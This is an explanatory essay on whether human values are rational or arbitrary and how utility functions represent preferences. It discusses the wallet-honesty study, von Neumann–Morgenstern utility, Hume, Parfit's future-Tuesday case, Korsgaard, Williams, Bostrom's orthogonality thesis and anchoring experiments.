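# Are human values rational or arbitrary, and can a utility function represent values that look irrational?

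## What do "rational", "arbitrary" and "utility" mean in this debate?

Decision theory studies how an agent's choices fit together with what the agent believes and wants. Its main tool is the utility function, which assigns numbers to outcomes in a way that reproduces the agent's preferences, or rankings of one option above another. Economists apply it to shoppers and investors, but it is much less clear how the theory should treat people who keep promises at a loss, reject unfair offers or refuse to put a price on some things. Philosophers disagree about whether such values can be rational or irrational at all. Whether a utility function can represent them is a separate dispute. People easily misunderstand each other in both disputes because the key words have more than one meaning.

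A hotel receptionist who is handed a lost wallet might take the trouble to email the owner instead of keeping the cash. In *Civic honesty around the globe*, Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues (2019) measured how common this is. Their assistants handed in 17,303 wallets at banks, hotels, museums, post offices and public offices in 40 countries, and the team recorded whether the employee contacted the supposed owner. Employees did so for 40% of wallets without money and 51% of wallets holding the local equivalent of $13.45. In the United States, the United Kingdom and Poland, where the team also tried a larger sum, the rate rose from 46% for wallets without money to 72% for wallets holding $94.15.

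A purely self-interested employee should email fewer owners when the wallets hold more cash. The 279 academic economists polled by Cohn and colleagues did not foresee the rise in reporting either. On average, they forecast a US reporting rate of 69% for a wallet without money and 66% for one with $94.15. Cohn and colleagues attribute the result to concern for the owner and a dislike of seeing oneself as a thief. The evidence for the concern is fairly good, since adding a key, which is valuable only to the owner, raised reporting by 9.2 percentage points. The evidence for the dislike is weaker, since it rests on surveys in which people rated how much keeping each wallet would feel like stealing.

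### Rational and arbitrary

Calling the receptionist irrational could mean that she chose badly for the ends she has. Philosophers would then say she lacked instrumental rationality, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) defines as something a person displays "insofar as she adopts suitable means to her ends". Way, in *Instrumental Rationality*, gives the example of someone who decides to give up smoking, for whom it would be rational to stop buying cigarettes and irrational to do nothing. By this definition, the receptionist's email was a mistake if she wanted as much money as possible, but a perfectly good move if she wanted the owner to have his key back. An observer who calls her irrational simply because she is $94 poorer than she could have been is assuming that her end was to make as much money as possible.

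The charge could also be that her ends are at fault because reason does not support caring about a stranger's key. Here "rational" means having ends that reason supports, and it is controversial whether anything is rational in this sense. *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality* notes that philosophers once commonly took instrumental rationality to be the whole of practical rationality, a view often attributed to David Hume. If they were right, a thief makes no error of reason by stealing when honesty does not serve his ends. *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason*, which defends a Kantian position, argues that unless some norms direct people to adopt certain ends, nothing requires them to take the means to the ends they have. Way raises a more ordinary worry, that the means to an end may be wicked or crazy, in which case one ought not to take them even if they would work well.

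The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) describes decision theory as a minimal account of rationality, which covers whether an agent's attitudes cohere but not which desires are appropriate or which beliefs are reasonable. Coherence is closely related to choosing good means to one's ends, but they may not be the same thing. Preferences can be consistent in many ways, and perhaps not all of them amount to preferring the means to one's ends.

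"Arbitrary" has a less settled meaning, but it often means that a value does not follow from reason, so nobody could argue another person into it. The economists George Stigler and Gary Becker wrote that most economists believed rational persuasion has no further role once a dispute comes down to a difference in tastes. *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*, a chapter on how economists model choice, rejects that belief with the example of Margaret, who prefers strawberry ice cream to coffee ice cream until she reads that strawberry ice cream has caused an outbreak of E. coli. But the news gives Margaret a reason to switch because she already wants to stay healthy, and the example leaves open whether reason has any bearing on that desire.

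People also call a value arbitrary when it is an accident of history, meaning that the person would not hold it if she had grown up elsewhere. In the wallet study, average reporting rates ranged from 14% to 76% across countries, and most of that variation remained after Cohn and colleagues controlled for national income. If upbringing explains some of it, a receptionist who reported the wallet might have kept it had she grown up in another country.

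Another complaint is that a preference shifts with irrelevant cues, such as the wording of a question. Economists usually assume that preferences do not depend on such framing, but *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* calls this assumption "scarcely tenable even as an extreme idealization", given the results of psychological experiments. Deciding which cues are irrelevant takes judgement. Someone can reasonably want coffee at seven in the morning and beer on a hot afternoon, because the hour and the heat affect how good each drink is. But the colour of a wallet should not affect whether a receptionist reports it or pockets it.

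Establishing one of these charges does not establish the others, though they are easy to conflate. A person's fondness for the food of their childhood is an accident of history, but it may be as steady as any of their other preferences. Steadiness also doesn't prove that reason supports a value, since a miser's desire to hoard money can be very steady.

### How a utility function is built

If someone ranks a holiday in Cardiff above one in Bangkok, and Bangkok above Amsterdam, any numbers in the same order can represent this ranking, such as 3, 2 and 1 or 100, 2 and 1. These numbers are called ordinal utilities, and they are enough as long as the person knows what each option will bring.

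Utilities that only rank outcomes are not enough to compare gambles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares a gamble with equal chances of outcomes numbered 2 and 4 to one with equal chances of outcomes numbered 0 and 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5, so the first gamble looks better. If the 5 is changed to a 10, the four outcomes stay in the same order, but the averages become 3 and 5, so the second gamble looks better.

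Frank Ramsey in 1926, and later the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, got round this by letting the agent's attitude to gambles fix the numbers. Give the worst holiday, Amsterdam, the number 0, and the best, Cardiff, the number 1. Then offer the agent a choice between Bangkok for certain and a lottery ticket that wins Cardiff with probability p and otherwise yields Amsterdam. With p close to 1 she takes the ticket, and with p close to 0 she takes Bangkok. Somewhere in between she finds the two equally good. Say this happens at p = 3/4. Then

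u(Bangkok) = 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 0 = 3/4,

and Bangkok sits three quarters of the way up her scale. The sum on the right is the ticket's expected utility, the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. An agent who would already swap Bangkok for a one-in-ten chance of Cardiff puts Bangkok at 1/10, hardly better than Amsterdam.

The construction takes for granted that the agent judges lotteries by their expected utility, and why should she? The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem of 1944 answers by deriving this from four conditions on her preferences:

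- Completeness: of any two options the agent prefers one or is indifferent, so she must have some ranking even of teaching two more people to read against letting two more people reach the age of sixty.
- Transitivity: whoever prefers cherries to blueberries and blueberries to strawberries also prefers cherries to strawberries.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the ranking, some lottery over A and C is exactly as good to the agent as B, so that even death has a probability small enough for her to cross a street to pick up $10.
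- Independence: adding the same third outcome to two options, with the same probability, does not change their order, so whoever prefers Cardiff to Bangkok also prefers a coin toss between Cardiff and Amsterdam to a coin toss between Bangkok and Amsterdam.

An agent's preferences over lotteries meet all four conditions if and only if some utility function represents her as maximising expected utility. This means that the function assigns a number to each outcome, and she ranks one lottery above another exactly when its expected utility is higher. A reward function, which engineers use to train some AI systems, gives a number at each step instead.

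The theorem also shows that the numbers are fixed only up to scale and zero point. If u represents the agent's preferences, so does a × u + b for any positive a and any b, and no other function does. If the holiday scale had run from 1 for Amsterdam to 5 for Cardiff, Bangkok would have come out at 4, which is 4 × 3/4 + 1. Celsius and Fahrenheit are related in the same way. On every permissible scale, the step from Amsterdam to Bangkok is three times the step from Bangkok to Cardiff, so that ratio is a fact about the agent's preferences, while Bangkok's utility of 4 depends on the choice of scale. Comparing two people's numbers requires further assumptions, because two travellers may agree on the ranking and on the 3/4 even if one would love Cardiff and the other finds it only the least bad option.

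None of the four conditions involves pleasure or self-interest. The word "utility" is misleading here because it used to mean pleasure. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences*, economists once largely agreed that people seek pleasure and prefer whatever gives them more of it. Early in the twentieth century, Vilfredo Pareto objected that nobody could measure pleasure accurately and that social scientists should make do with rankings. After that, theorists stopped using utility to explain preferences and treated it as a number derived from them. So saying that the receptionist returned the wallet because returning it had more utility for her doesn't explain why she did it.

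She can still have a utility function. Suppose her best outcome is that the wallet reaches its owner without her spending time or money, her worst is that it disappears for good, and the middle one is that it reaches him after she spends an afternoon delivering it. If she finds the delivery exactly as good as posting the wallet for free with a 90% chance that it arrives, the middle outcome gets a utility of 0.9. For a colleague who would be equally content with a 40% chance, it gets 0.4, because he minds the lost afternoon more relative to the owner's loss. A third employee would most like to keep the cash, so even his ranking of the outcomes is different. If their other preferences meet the theory's conditions, none of the three is irrational under the theory.

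"Preference" has a wider meaning in the theory than in conversation. We might ordinarily say that Bonnie preferred to go out but stayed at home because she had promised to babysit. *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* points out that economists would say she preferred to stay at home because she had promised. Her preference, in this sense, takes in everything that influences her choice except her beliefs and the limits on what she can do.

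### Choices or states of mind

Behaviourists define a preference as only a pattern of choice. To prefer A to B is to choose A when B is also on offer, or to be disposed to, and a utility function summarises such choices. Mentalists hold that a preference is a state of mind, typically a judgement that A is better all things considered, and that it helps to cause the choice. Paul Samuelson proposed the behaviourist definition to economists in 1938, and it remains popular among them, though most philosophers of decision theory are mentalists.

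Behaviourism is attractive because it applies widely. Thoma (2021), in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, observes that people choose by habit, on impulse, from a sense of obligation or after long calculation, and that researchers have applied decision theory fruitfully to rats and pigeons. If preferences are only patterns of choice, the theory covers all these choosers, provided they are consistent, without first having to explain their psychology.

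Mentalists reply that if a preference is just the act of choosing, it can neither cause the choice nor give a reason for it. They also point to Romeo, who finds Juliet apparently dead and takes poison. He could in fact have eloped with her, so a strict behaviourist has to say that he preferred death to eloping. *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* concludes from this case that choices reveal preferences only to someone who already knows the chooser's beliefs. Thoma concedes that the theorist should describe the options as the agent sees them, but maintains that preference can still be treated as choice among options described that way. The chapter replies that such choices can no longer simply be observed. That seems right, and it means behaviourism loses much of the scientific cleanliness that Samuelson wanted from it, though it keeps the scope that Thoma cares about.

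Thoma's own case against mentalism starts with an example in which she drinks coffee one morning and tea the next. Her flatmate explains that she likes the taste of coffee better but wanted calm nerves before an important meeting. A decision-theoretic model cannot simply use "prefers coffee", because her choices would then contradict each other. It needs outcomes such as "coffee, on a day with an important meeting, with enough left in the tin". Thoma doubts that people have attitudes to anything so detailed. In her account, a broad liking for coffee and a broad worry about nerves explain the choice, and the theorist has to infer both from the pattern of her choices.

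The wallet study fits this picture fairly well. A table of preferences over wallets with and without a key, at several sums of money, would record what employees do but not why. Cohn and colleagues inferred concern for the owner by comparing one kind of wallet with another. A mentalist can accept this and add that the concern is a state of mind that causes people to write emails. Thoma would accept this too, since she objects only to placing such states in the model's own preferences.

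The choice between these readings also matters for the theorem, especially for completeness. If preference is choice, completeness holds almost automatically, because a person facing two options will end up doing something. If preference is a judgement, she may have no judgement about how two more readers compare with two more sixty-year-olds, and it is far from obvious that she is rationally required to form one.

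## Can a preference be irrational in itself?

None of the four conditions of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem rules out any single preference, however odd. Many philosophers think this is right because reason can't determine what people should ultimately want, an idea they usually trace to the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume. Their opponents think some preferences are irrational in themselves, and have tried to show this by imagining people whose wants are consistent but seem mad.

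### Hume on reason and passion

In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, Hume argues that reason and passion cannot struggle against each other, though people often say that they do and that a wise person lets reason win. He holds that reasoning alone never makes anyone act. For example, a merchant adds up his accounts with someone because he wants to know how much will settle his debt. The arithmetic directs what he does next, but he would not have begun it if he had been indifferent to the debt. Hume adds that only an impulse can hold back another impulse, so reasoning alone cannot restrain a passion either, and what feels like reason restraining anger must be some calmer passion. He thinks people overlook this because passions such as benevolence and the love of life stir so little emotion that people mistake them for reasoning.

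He also argues from the nature of passions, a word he uses for both desires and emotions. A belief represents the world, and it is contrary to reason when it misrepresents the world. A passion, Hume says, does not represent anything. Being angry is a state a man is in, like being thirsty or more than five feet tall. If his anger represents nothing, it cannot misrepresent anything, so it cannot be contrary to reason.

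Hume allows two cases in which people can loosely call a passion unreasonable. It may rest on a belief in something that does not exist, or it may lead someone to choose means that will not achieve the end. A man may long for a fruit because he thinks it delicious, but the longing stops once somebody convinces him that it isn't. Strictly speaking, Hume adds, only the judgement is unreasonable. He therefore holds that, without a false judgement, it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on one's finger, to choose one's own ruin to spare a stranger some slight uneasiness, or to prefer what one admits is the lesser good for oneself.

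A preference can be morally unacceptable without being irrational. Hume could still call a man wicked for preferring the destruction of the world to a scratch on his finger, because he thought moral judgements came from feeling.

The argument from representation assumes that only something true or false can be contrary to reason. Parfit (1984) rejects this assumption in *Reasons and Persons*. He says that there are reasons for acting as well as for believing, and that a desire can be irrational simply because it gives a person no good reason to act on it. He adds that a person's reason for acting is seldom the desire itself. Someone who helps a stranger usually does so because the stranger needs help. Hume's followers can reply that the stranger's need is a reason only for a helper who cares about it, just as a book on the causes of the First World War is worth reading only for someone who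 wants to know them. Parfit accepts this about the book and leaves it open about the stranger. Hume's point that desires cannot be false therefore does not settle the dispute, which is about whether there are reasons for wanting things that do not come from further wants.

In *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993), the philosopher John Broome describes an extreme Humean, who holds that no preference can be irrational, and a moderate Humean, who adds that some combinations of preferences are irrational. Suppose you would rather be in Glasgow than in Hull, and you do not care which train you sit on. A moderate Humean will say that it is irrational for you to prefer the train to Hull. She will say the same if you prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Decision theory fits the moderate view because its conditions constrain combinations of preferences. But Broome argues, as Mamou recounts, that without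 some further constraint the moderate view collapses into the extreme one.

Hume himself may not have been even a moderate Humean. Broome credits him with the rule about means, but Hume blamed badly chosen means on false judgement, not on the preference. Donald Hubin, who defends a modern version of the view, writes in *The Groundless Normativity of Instrumental Rationality* (2001) that in the usual terminology "Hume seems not to be a Humean".

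### The man who ignores future Tuesdays

Parfit's best-known counterexample to the view that no preference is irrational in itself is a man who cares a great deal, and equally, about the quality of all his future experiences except those on Tuesdays. He is indifferent to any pain or pleasure on those days. If he needs an operation, he will choose a very painful one next Tuesday over a much less painful one next Wednesday.

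Parfit removes every mistake that Hume could point to. The man knows that the Tuesday operation will hurt more and that he himself will suffer the pain. He also knows that Tuesday is just a conventional name on a calendar, and his indifference doesn't rest on a religious belief, a superstition or any other reason.

His preferences are also consistent, as a utility function for them shows. Let p stand for the amount of pain he will feel on a given day, and add up the days with a weight w for each:

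U = −(w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃ + …), where w is 0 for a Tuesday and 1 for any other day.

An agony of 100 on Tuesday gives U = 0, and a twinge of 1 on Wednesday gives U = −1, so he chooses the agony. If he ranks gambles by the average value of U, he meets all four conditions of the theorem. A moderate Humean who relies on those conditions alone therefore cannot call his preference irrational.

Parfit argues that a preference can be irrational in itself. He imagines a man who would choose agony on a future Tuesday over mild pain on any other day. The man can explain this only by saying that the agony will be on a Tuesday, and Parfit replies that this is no reason to prefer it. He concludes that it is irrational to prefer the worse of two pains for no reason.

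A Humean is likely to object that everyone has some preferences they cannot give reasons for, so the man who is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays should not have to explain his. Parfit himself says that it is not irrational to love cold showers or to hate the sound of squeaking chalk, even though people who hate it cannot explain why very similar squeaks don't bother them. His answer to the objection is that liking or disliking a sensation is different from choosing which disliked sensation to undergo. Nobody is irrational for finding one experience more painful than another, but someone who chooses the more painful one needs a reason. People often have such a reason, because they regard the pain as penance, want to toughen themselves for later pains, or believe that suffering brings wisdom, but the Tuesday man has none.

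*examples of irrational desires* (2007), a blog post about the same case, objects that the man's indifference is incoherent because it is ad hoc and "fails to treat like cases alike". This objection is attractive against a Humean because it seems to hold the man only to his own concern about pain. But it depends on a judgement about which cases are alike. To the man, a pain on Tuesday and a pain on Wednesday differ in what matters, and he is as consistent in treating them differently as other people are in treating their own children and strangers differently. It seems right that the day of the week makes no difference to how bad a pain is, but that is a judgement about what is worth caring about, and a Humean denies that reason supplies such judgements.

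Parfit tries to strengthen this judgement by comparing imaginary attitudes with common ones. Many people care less about pain the further off it is. He imagines a man who instead cares equally about everything in the next twelve months and half as much about everything later. This man will choose three weeks of pain thirteen months from now over two weeks of pain eleven months from now, because he counts the three weeks as one and a half. His reason is that the longer ordeal is more than a year away. Parfit finds it hard to see how a pain could matter half as much because it comes in the 53rd week rather than the 52nd. He also imagines a man who gives generously to victims of fire or flood within a mile of his home but will not help those who live a mile and a quarter away. Parfit says that caring for nobody is deplorable but may not be irrational, and that caring more about one's own community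 is not irrational. But he thinks it is irrational to let an arbitrary line, in time or space, decide how much suffering matters.

The man with the twelve-month line gives a moderate Humean more to criticize than the Tuesday man does. In two months, the pains will be nine and eleven months away, both inside his year. He will then count them as 2 and 3 and wish he had chosen the shorter one. His preferences reverse as the dates approach, even though he learns nothing new. Weights that depend only on the day of the week never produce this reversal, so the Tuesday man is the purer test of whether a preference can be irrational by itself.

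### Street's reply

The philosopher Sharon Street, who thinks that what matters depends on what we already value, replied in *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) that the man seems mad only because Parfit has told us so little about him. The blog post *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) describes two ways she completes the story, then proposes a third.

Perhaps the man ignores Tuesdays only while they are in the future. This reading is closest to what Parfit wrote, since his man cares in the normal way about what happens to him during a Tuesday. On Monday he arranges the agonising operation, and at midnight he is horrified and tries to cancel it. Street compares his earlier and later selves to parties at war, with the earlier selves plotting against the Tuesday self. The plot may be objectionable, but then our unease could come from what one self does to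 another rather than from the preference about Tuesdays.

Street's other suggestion is that the man stays indifferent when Tuesday arrives. She calls this character Indy and supposes that, through some bizarre evolutionary history, he enters a state of detachment once a week. On Tuesdays he feels pain without being distressed by it, as a Buddhist monk might feel hot coals. If Indy were locked in a dungeon with no calendar, he could notice that he had stopped minding the pain and infer that it must be Tuesday. Once we imagine him this way, his choice of operation looks sensible.

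The blog post objects that Indy is no longer the man Parfit had in mind. His Tuesday pains feel different from his other pains, so he may not care about Tuesdays as such and may just prefer to have his pains when they won't make him suffer. To separate the two motives, the post offers him a choice between intense suffering on Tuesday and moderate suffering on Wednesday, both produced by a machine. If necessary, the machine will make him believe on Tuesday that it is Wednesday, so that his detachment never sets in. If Indy chooses the moderate suffering, he was never indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays. If he chooses the intense suffering, he does have the preference Parfit had in mind, and the post finds him "as irrational as ever".

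The objection succeeds against Indy, because Street made him look sane by changing what happens to him. But her reply shows how hard it is to describe the case Parfit needs. Being in agony seems to involve wanting it to stop, so it is doubtful that anyone could be in agony and not mind at all. The machine avoids this problem by making the man believe, falsely, that it is Wednesday, so that he minds the pain. This does give him a false belief, but only while the pain lasts. Nobody has deceived him about anything when he makes the choice, and Parfit calls the preference behind that choice irrational.

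The post supports its verdict that the undeceived chooser is irrational only with an intuition, which most people probably share. A determined Humean can still say that the man is alien to us and very unlucky, and that we are mistaking strangeness for a failure of reason. The example doesn't force her to give up this view, but she has to say the same about every preference of this kind, including a preference to be tortured every Tuesday for life.

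### Does "take the means to your ends" need a justification?

Kantian philosophers challenge what seems to be the safest part of the moderate Humean position, the claim that people ought to take the means to their ends. Christine Korsgaard, the best-known of these critics, asks where that "ought" comes from.

Korsgaard (1999), in *The Myth of Egoism*, distinguishes mistakes from true irrationality. A woman who adds dry vermouth and olives to a glass of white vinegar, thinking it is vodka, has made a mistake, but her action makes sense given what she believes. She would be truly irrational if she understood what would achieve her end and still failed to do it. Korsgaard argues that many of her opponents cannot account for such irrationality. In their view, once someone understands that she must visit the dentist to get something she wants, she will be motivated to go. If she stays at home,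 either she did not want that thing or she did not understand that she needed the visit. But then "you really ought to see a dentist" only predicts what she would be motivated to do if she understood her situation, and does not recommend that she go.

In *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason*, Korsgaard turns this argument on Hume. Hubin quotes her as saying that Hume identifies a person's end with what he wants most, and seems to take what he wants most to be whatever he actually does. If so, nobody could fail to pursue his ends, and the rule about means could not guide anyone. To avoid this result, a Humean has to separate a person's ends from what the person does. He could say that a person's ends are what she has reason to want, but that lets reason judge ends. Or he could say that they are what she "really" wants, as opposed to what tempts her at the moment. Then he has to add that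 she ought to do what she really wants, and Korsgaard points out that this is a rule about which ends to serve, not about means. So the Humean has relied on a kind of requirement that he says does not exist. Korsgaard's own view in the paper is that the rule about means gets its authority from the agent's autonomy, as moral requirements do.

Hubin agrees with part of this. If a preference is nothing more than a pattern of choice, he says, then people maximise their utility whatever they do, and the theory gives no basis for telling anyone to do otherwise. He thinks we should therefore drop that account of preference. His example is Amelia, who wants a healthy relationship with her overbearing mother. She keeps making remarks that start quarrels she does not want, so her actions do not match what she wants. Suppose she then learns to hold her tongue, hoping that harmony will make her mother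 less overbearing. If standing up to her mother is the only thing that would achieve this, Amelia is now pursuing the wrong thing given her own ends. A Humean can tell her so without judging those ends.

This answers the charge that Humeans cannot criticise anyone, but not the question of why Amelia's ends give her reasons. Hubin (1999), in *What's Special about Humeanism*, had already split the Humean view into two claims. The first is that a person who has a reason for an end also has a reason for the means. Hubin considers this almost beyond dispute, and Korsgaard could accept it. The second is that all reasons for acting ultimately come from what the agent desires or values. Hubin concedes that this is not a claim about means, so Korsgaard is right that Humeans hold more than a rule about means, but he denies that the second claim needs a justification.

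Hubin argues by analogy with law that a person's ultimate ends are neither rationally advisable nor inadvisable. A parking fine is legally valid because a by-law permits it, the by-law is valid because a statute permits it, and so on. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart held that this chain ends in a basic rule that is neither valid nor invalid, which people in a society accept as the test of what counts as law. Asking whether the basic rule is valid is like asking whether the standard metre bar in Paris is correct. Hubin thinks a person's ultimate ends are likewise brute facts about her, and that calling an action rationally advisable just means that it stands in the right relation to them.

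Hubin admits that calling an action rationally advisable, in his sense, does not endorse it. He would urge committed Nazis to act against the reasons that their fundamental values give them. A Kantian will think that he has abandoned the subject, because Korsgaard asked what authority reasons have over us and he answers that they have much less than she supposed. But her argument was meant to expose a contradiction in the Humean view, and giving reasons less authority is not a contradiction. Hubin also fairly objects that critics who insist an adequate theory must be able to condemn ultimate ends are assuming what is in dispute.

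Even if Korsgaard is right that reason requires some ends, her argument may not show that the Tuesday man is irrational. That would take a further argument that reason forbids indifference to Tuesdays. Parfit's case against him does not use Korsgaard's argument.

### What a better-informed person would want

A popular position between Hume's and Parfit's is that we can criticise what someone wants now by comparing it with what she would want if she knew more and thought more clearly, but we can't criticise an end from a standpoint outside everyone's perspective.

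Bernard Williams's *Internal and External Reasons* (1979) is the classic statement of the view that a person has a reason to do something only if sound deliberation could lead him to it from what already motivates him, including his loyalties and projects as well as his cravings. Williams called such reasons "internal" and doubted that there are any others. In one of his examples, a man wants a gin and tonic and believes that the bottle in front of him contains gin, when it contains petrol. Williams says that the man has no reason to mix it with tonic and drink it, whatever he thinks. Williams also borrowed from Henry James the story of Owen Wingrave, whose family insists that he must join the army because his ancestors were soldiers. Owen hates everything about military life. If nothing he cares about could lead him to enlist, then in Williams's view he has no reason to, however strongly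 his family feels about it.

Deliberation can clarify what a person wants as well as correct factual mistakes. Hubin imagines someone who desperately wants the respect of his estranged brother. A psychosurgeon offers to forcibly anaesthetise the brother and operate on his brain until he feels that respect. Most people in this position would say that they do not want respect that way, and they might realise only on hearing the offer that they had wanted to earn it. They would have learned something about an end they already had, without anyone imposing a new one.

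The main argument for Williams's view is that reasons must be able to motivate people, and only what connects with a person's existing motives can do that. Korsgaard (1986), in *Skepticism about practical reason*, replies that this argument assumes its conclusion. If reason had no content that could guide action, it could not motivate anyone on its own. But if a principle of reason required Owen to do something, he would be moved by it insofar as he was rational. So Williams must first show that there are no such principles, and he can't do that by appealing to facts about motivation. This reply seems correct, but it only removes an argument against Kantian principles without supplying such a principle.

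Parfit objects to a version of the middle position that he calls the Deliberative Theory. It holds that we have most reason to do whatever would best achieve what we would want after "ideal deliberation", which means knowing the relevant facts, thinking clearly and being free from distorting influences. Suppose that someone meets this standard and still prefers that the world be destroyed rather than that his finger be scratched. The theory implies that if he owned a Doomsday Machine, it would be rational for him to use it. A defender might reply that nobody who thought clearly could have such a preference. Parfit answers that if this is true by definition, the defender has built a list of irrational desires into the phrase "thinking clearly". If it is a prediction about human beings, it might be false, and a complete theory should not depend on whether it happens to be true.

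The Tuesday man passes this test, because Parfit stipulates that the man knows all the facts. Parfit therefore prefers his Critical Present-aim Theory. Under this theory, people still have most reason to do what would best fulfil their present desires, but irrational desires don't count, and some desires may be rationally required.

In ordinary life the two theories may rarely disagree. Parfit searched for real examples of desires that are irrational in themselves and found surprisingly few. Some people at the edge of a precipice feel an urge to jump although they don't want to die. For some of them this is a desire to soar through the air, and Parfit thinks we can rationally envy birds. He mentions a claim that certain Japanese couples leap to their deaths at the height of their ecstasy. If they want their lives to end at the best point, he says, the desire is unusual but not clearly irrational.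 He also defends Thomas Nagel's example of a whim, wanting there to be parsley on the moon. Most complaints about what people want seem to concern ignorance, confusion or passing temptation, and an informed-desire view can account for all of these. But it gives no grounds for condemning someone who has thought everything through and still wants something dreadful.

### Intelligence and final goals

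The philosopher Nick Bostrom raised a similar question about machines in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). His orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. For example, a very intelligent system might have making paperclips as its only final goal. The thesis sounds like Hume's view applied to computers, and people on both sides often treat it that way.

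But Bostrom's thesis is about intelligence, by which he means skill at prediction, planning and reasoning about means. He discusses the Tuesday man and points out that we need not decide whether Parfit is right to call him irrational, so long as we agree that he could be intelligent. If Parfit is right, a superintelligent paperclip maker would be irrational but no less capable of making paperclips.

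Bostrom's thesis is closer to Hume's claim about the merchant, that reasoning by itself never moves anyone to act. If that claim holds for every possible agent, no amount of reasoning will give a machine a new final goal unless something it already wants leads it there. But Bostrom's thesis could be true even if Hume's claim is false. Even if some moral beliefs do motivate whoever holds them, a machine might be superb at planning and never form those beliefs. Korsgaard's account of irrationality also supports this point, because she insists that agents can violate a genuine principle of reason. If she is right, a Kantian principle could be true without every clever agent obeying it. To refute Bostrom, someone would have to show that an agent cannot get beyond a certain level of skill at planning without acquiring particular goals. The thesis is only about what is possible, so it does not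 predict which goals any actual AI system will have.

"The utility function is not up for grabs" is a popular maxim on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI risk. It can mean several things, not all of which rely on Hume. One reading is that theorists should look for a fault in a decision rule before they rewrite the values of someone whose values conflict with its result. Parfit could accept this advice, because a theorist can describe a man's preferences accurately and still think them irrational. The maxim can also mean that nobody's ultimate ends are open to rational criticism. This is the Humean position, and it needs support from Hume's argument or Hubin's.

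Even if Humeans are right, the maxim does not imply that an agent never has reason to change its own ends. Hubin supposes that Amelia values a healthy relationship with her mother for its own sake but cannot have one, and that she will keep putting time and effort into it as long as she values it. She would achieve more of her other ends if she stopped wanting this one, so her own ends give her a reason to try to stop. An ideal maximiser would not have her problem, because it would stop trying as soon as it saw that the effort was wasted, and it could keep the desire.

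## Does the origin of human values make them arbitrary?

Humeans think that criticism of what someone wants has to stop at her ultimate ends. This assumes that she has some ends before anybody asks about them. Psychologists have found that people sometimes invent an answer on the spot when asked what something is worth to them, and that irrelevant details can sway the answer. Other values last for decades, but they come from upbringing and natural selection, and it is not obvious why either would produce good ones.

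### Prices made up on the spot

In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec asked 55 MIT business students to price six products, including a cordless keyboard, two bottles of wine and some Belgian chocolates. For each product, each student first said whether she would buy it for a number of dollars equal to the last two digits of her social security number, then wrote down the most she would pay. Either answer could lead to a real purchase, so she had some incentive to be honest.

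Students whose two digits were in the top fifth offered $56 for the keyboard on average, and students in the bottom fifth offered $16, though the digits have nothing to do with how good a keyboard is. For the cheaper wine, the averages were $28 and $9. Researchers call a number that shifts later answers towards it an anchor. But the students' rankings were very orderly. More than 95% of them ranked the keyboard above a cordless trackball and the better wine above the ordinary one.

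Ariely and colleagues think that people usually have only a rough range of acceptable prices for such things. Suppose a student would pay somewhere between $5 and $30 for the ordinary wine and between $10 and $50 for the rare one, and her digits are 25. Her tastes don't settle whether she should pay $25 for the ordinary bottle, so something trivial may tip her into saying yes. If she does, she has to price the ordinary wine at $25 or more and the rare wine higher still. Her prices then end up in a sensible order, even though something trivial determined their level.

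To rule out the possibility that the students just didn't know how much they would enjoy the products, the team switched to something people could sample in full before pricing it, a 30-second high-pitched scream played through headphones. They asked some participants whether they would listen again for 10 cents and others whether they would for 50 cents. Everyone then named the smallest payment they would accept for screams of 10, 30 and 60 seconds. Participants who had been asked about 50 cents wanted 60 cents on average, and those who had been asked about 10 cents wanted 40. Both groups wanted more for longer screams, and the gap between the groups did not close over nine rounds.

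The gap also persisted in an auction. In each round, the three lowest bidders heard the sound and were paid the fourth-lowest bid. People who had started from 10 cents bid an average of 67 cents to listen to a 60-second scream, while people who had started from a dollar bid $2.11. Bidders could see each other's bids, and the bids within each group converged, but each group settled around its own arbitrary level.

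Another experiment is evidence against the idea that participants took the number as a hint about the right price. In it, 44 students heard three different sounds. One group saw anchors of 10, 50 and 90 cents, in that order, and the other saw them in reverse. By the third sound, everyone had seen the same three numbers, so if the students had treated them as information, both groups should have asked for the same amount. Instead, those who had begun at 90 cents asked for 63 cents and those who had begun at 10 cents asked for 45.

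Later researchers have mostly found smaller anchoring effects. In *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments*, Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis repeated the pricing task with students in a laboratory, using random numbers from a computer. They asked 79 students for the lowest price at which they would sell each of six products. Students with the highest numbers asked for 1.1 to 1.4 times as much as those with the lowest for five of the products, and about three times as much for the sixth, a calculator. The numbers made almost no difference when another 78 students said what they would pay, and no detectable difference when 108 students priced simple lotteries, such as an even chance of $100. Fudenberg and colleagues conclude that anchoring is real but small, and that it may disappear when people are familiar with what they are pricing.

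*The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments* (Yoon, Fong and Dimoka, 2019) defends the original finding. Yoon, Fong and Dimoka suspected that the laboratory setting or the computer's random numbers explained the weak results, so they varied both. Neither made the difference they expected. Anchors shifted what people would pay throughout, by amounts in the middle of the range found in earlier studies. Their comparison across studies suggests that an anchor has the most effect when it falls among the prices people might plausibly give. If so, the same procedure could produce a large effect with some goods and a very small one with others.

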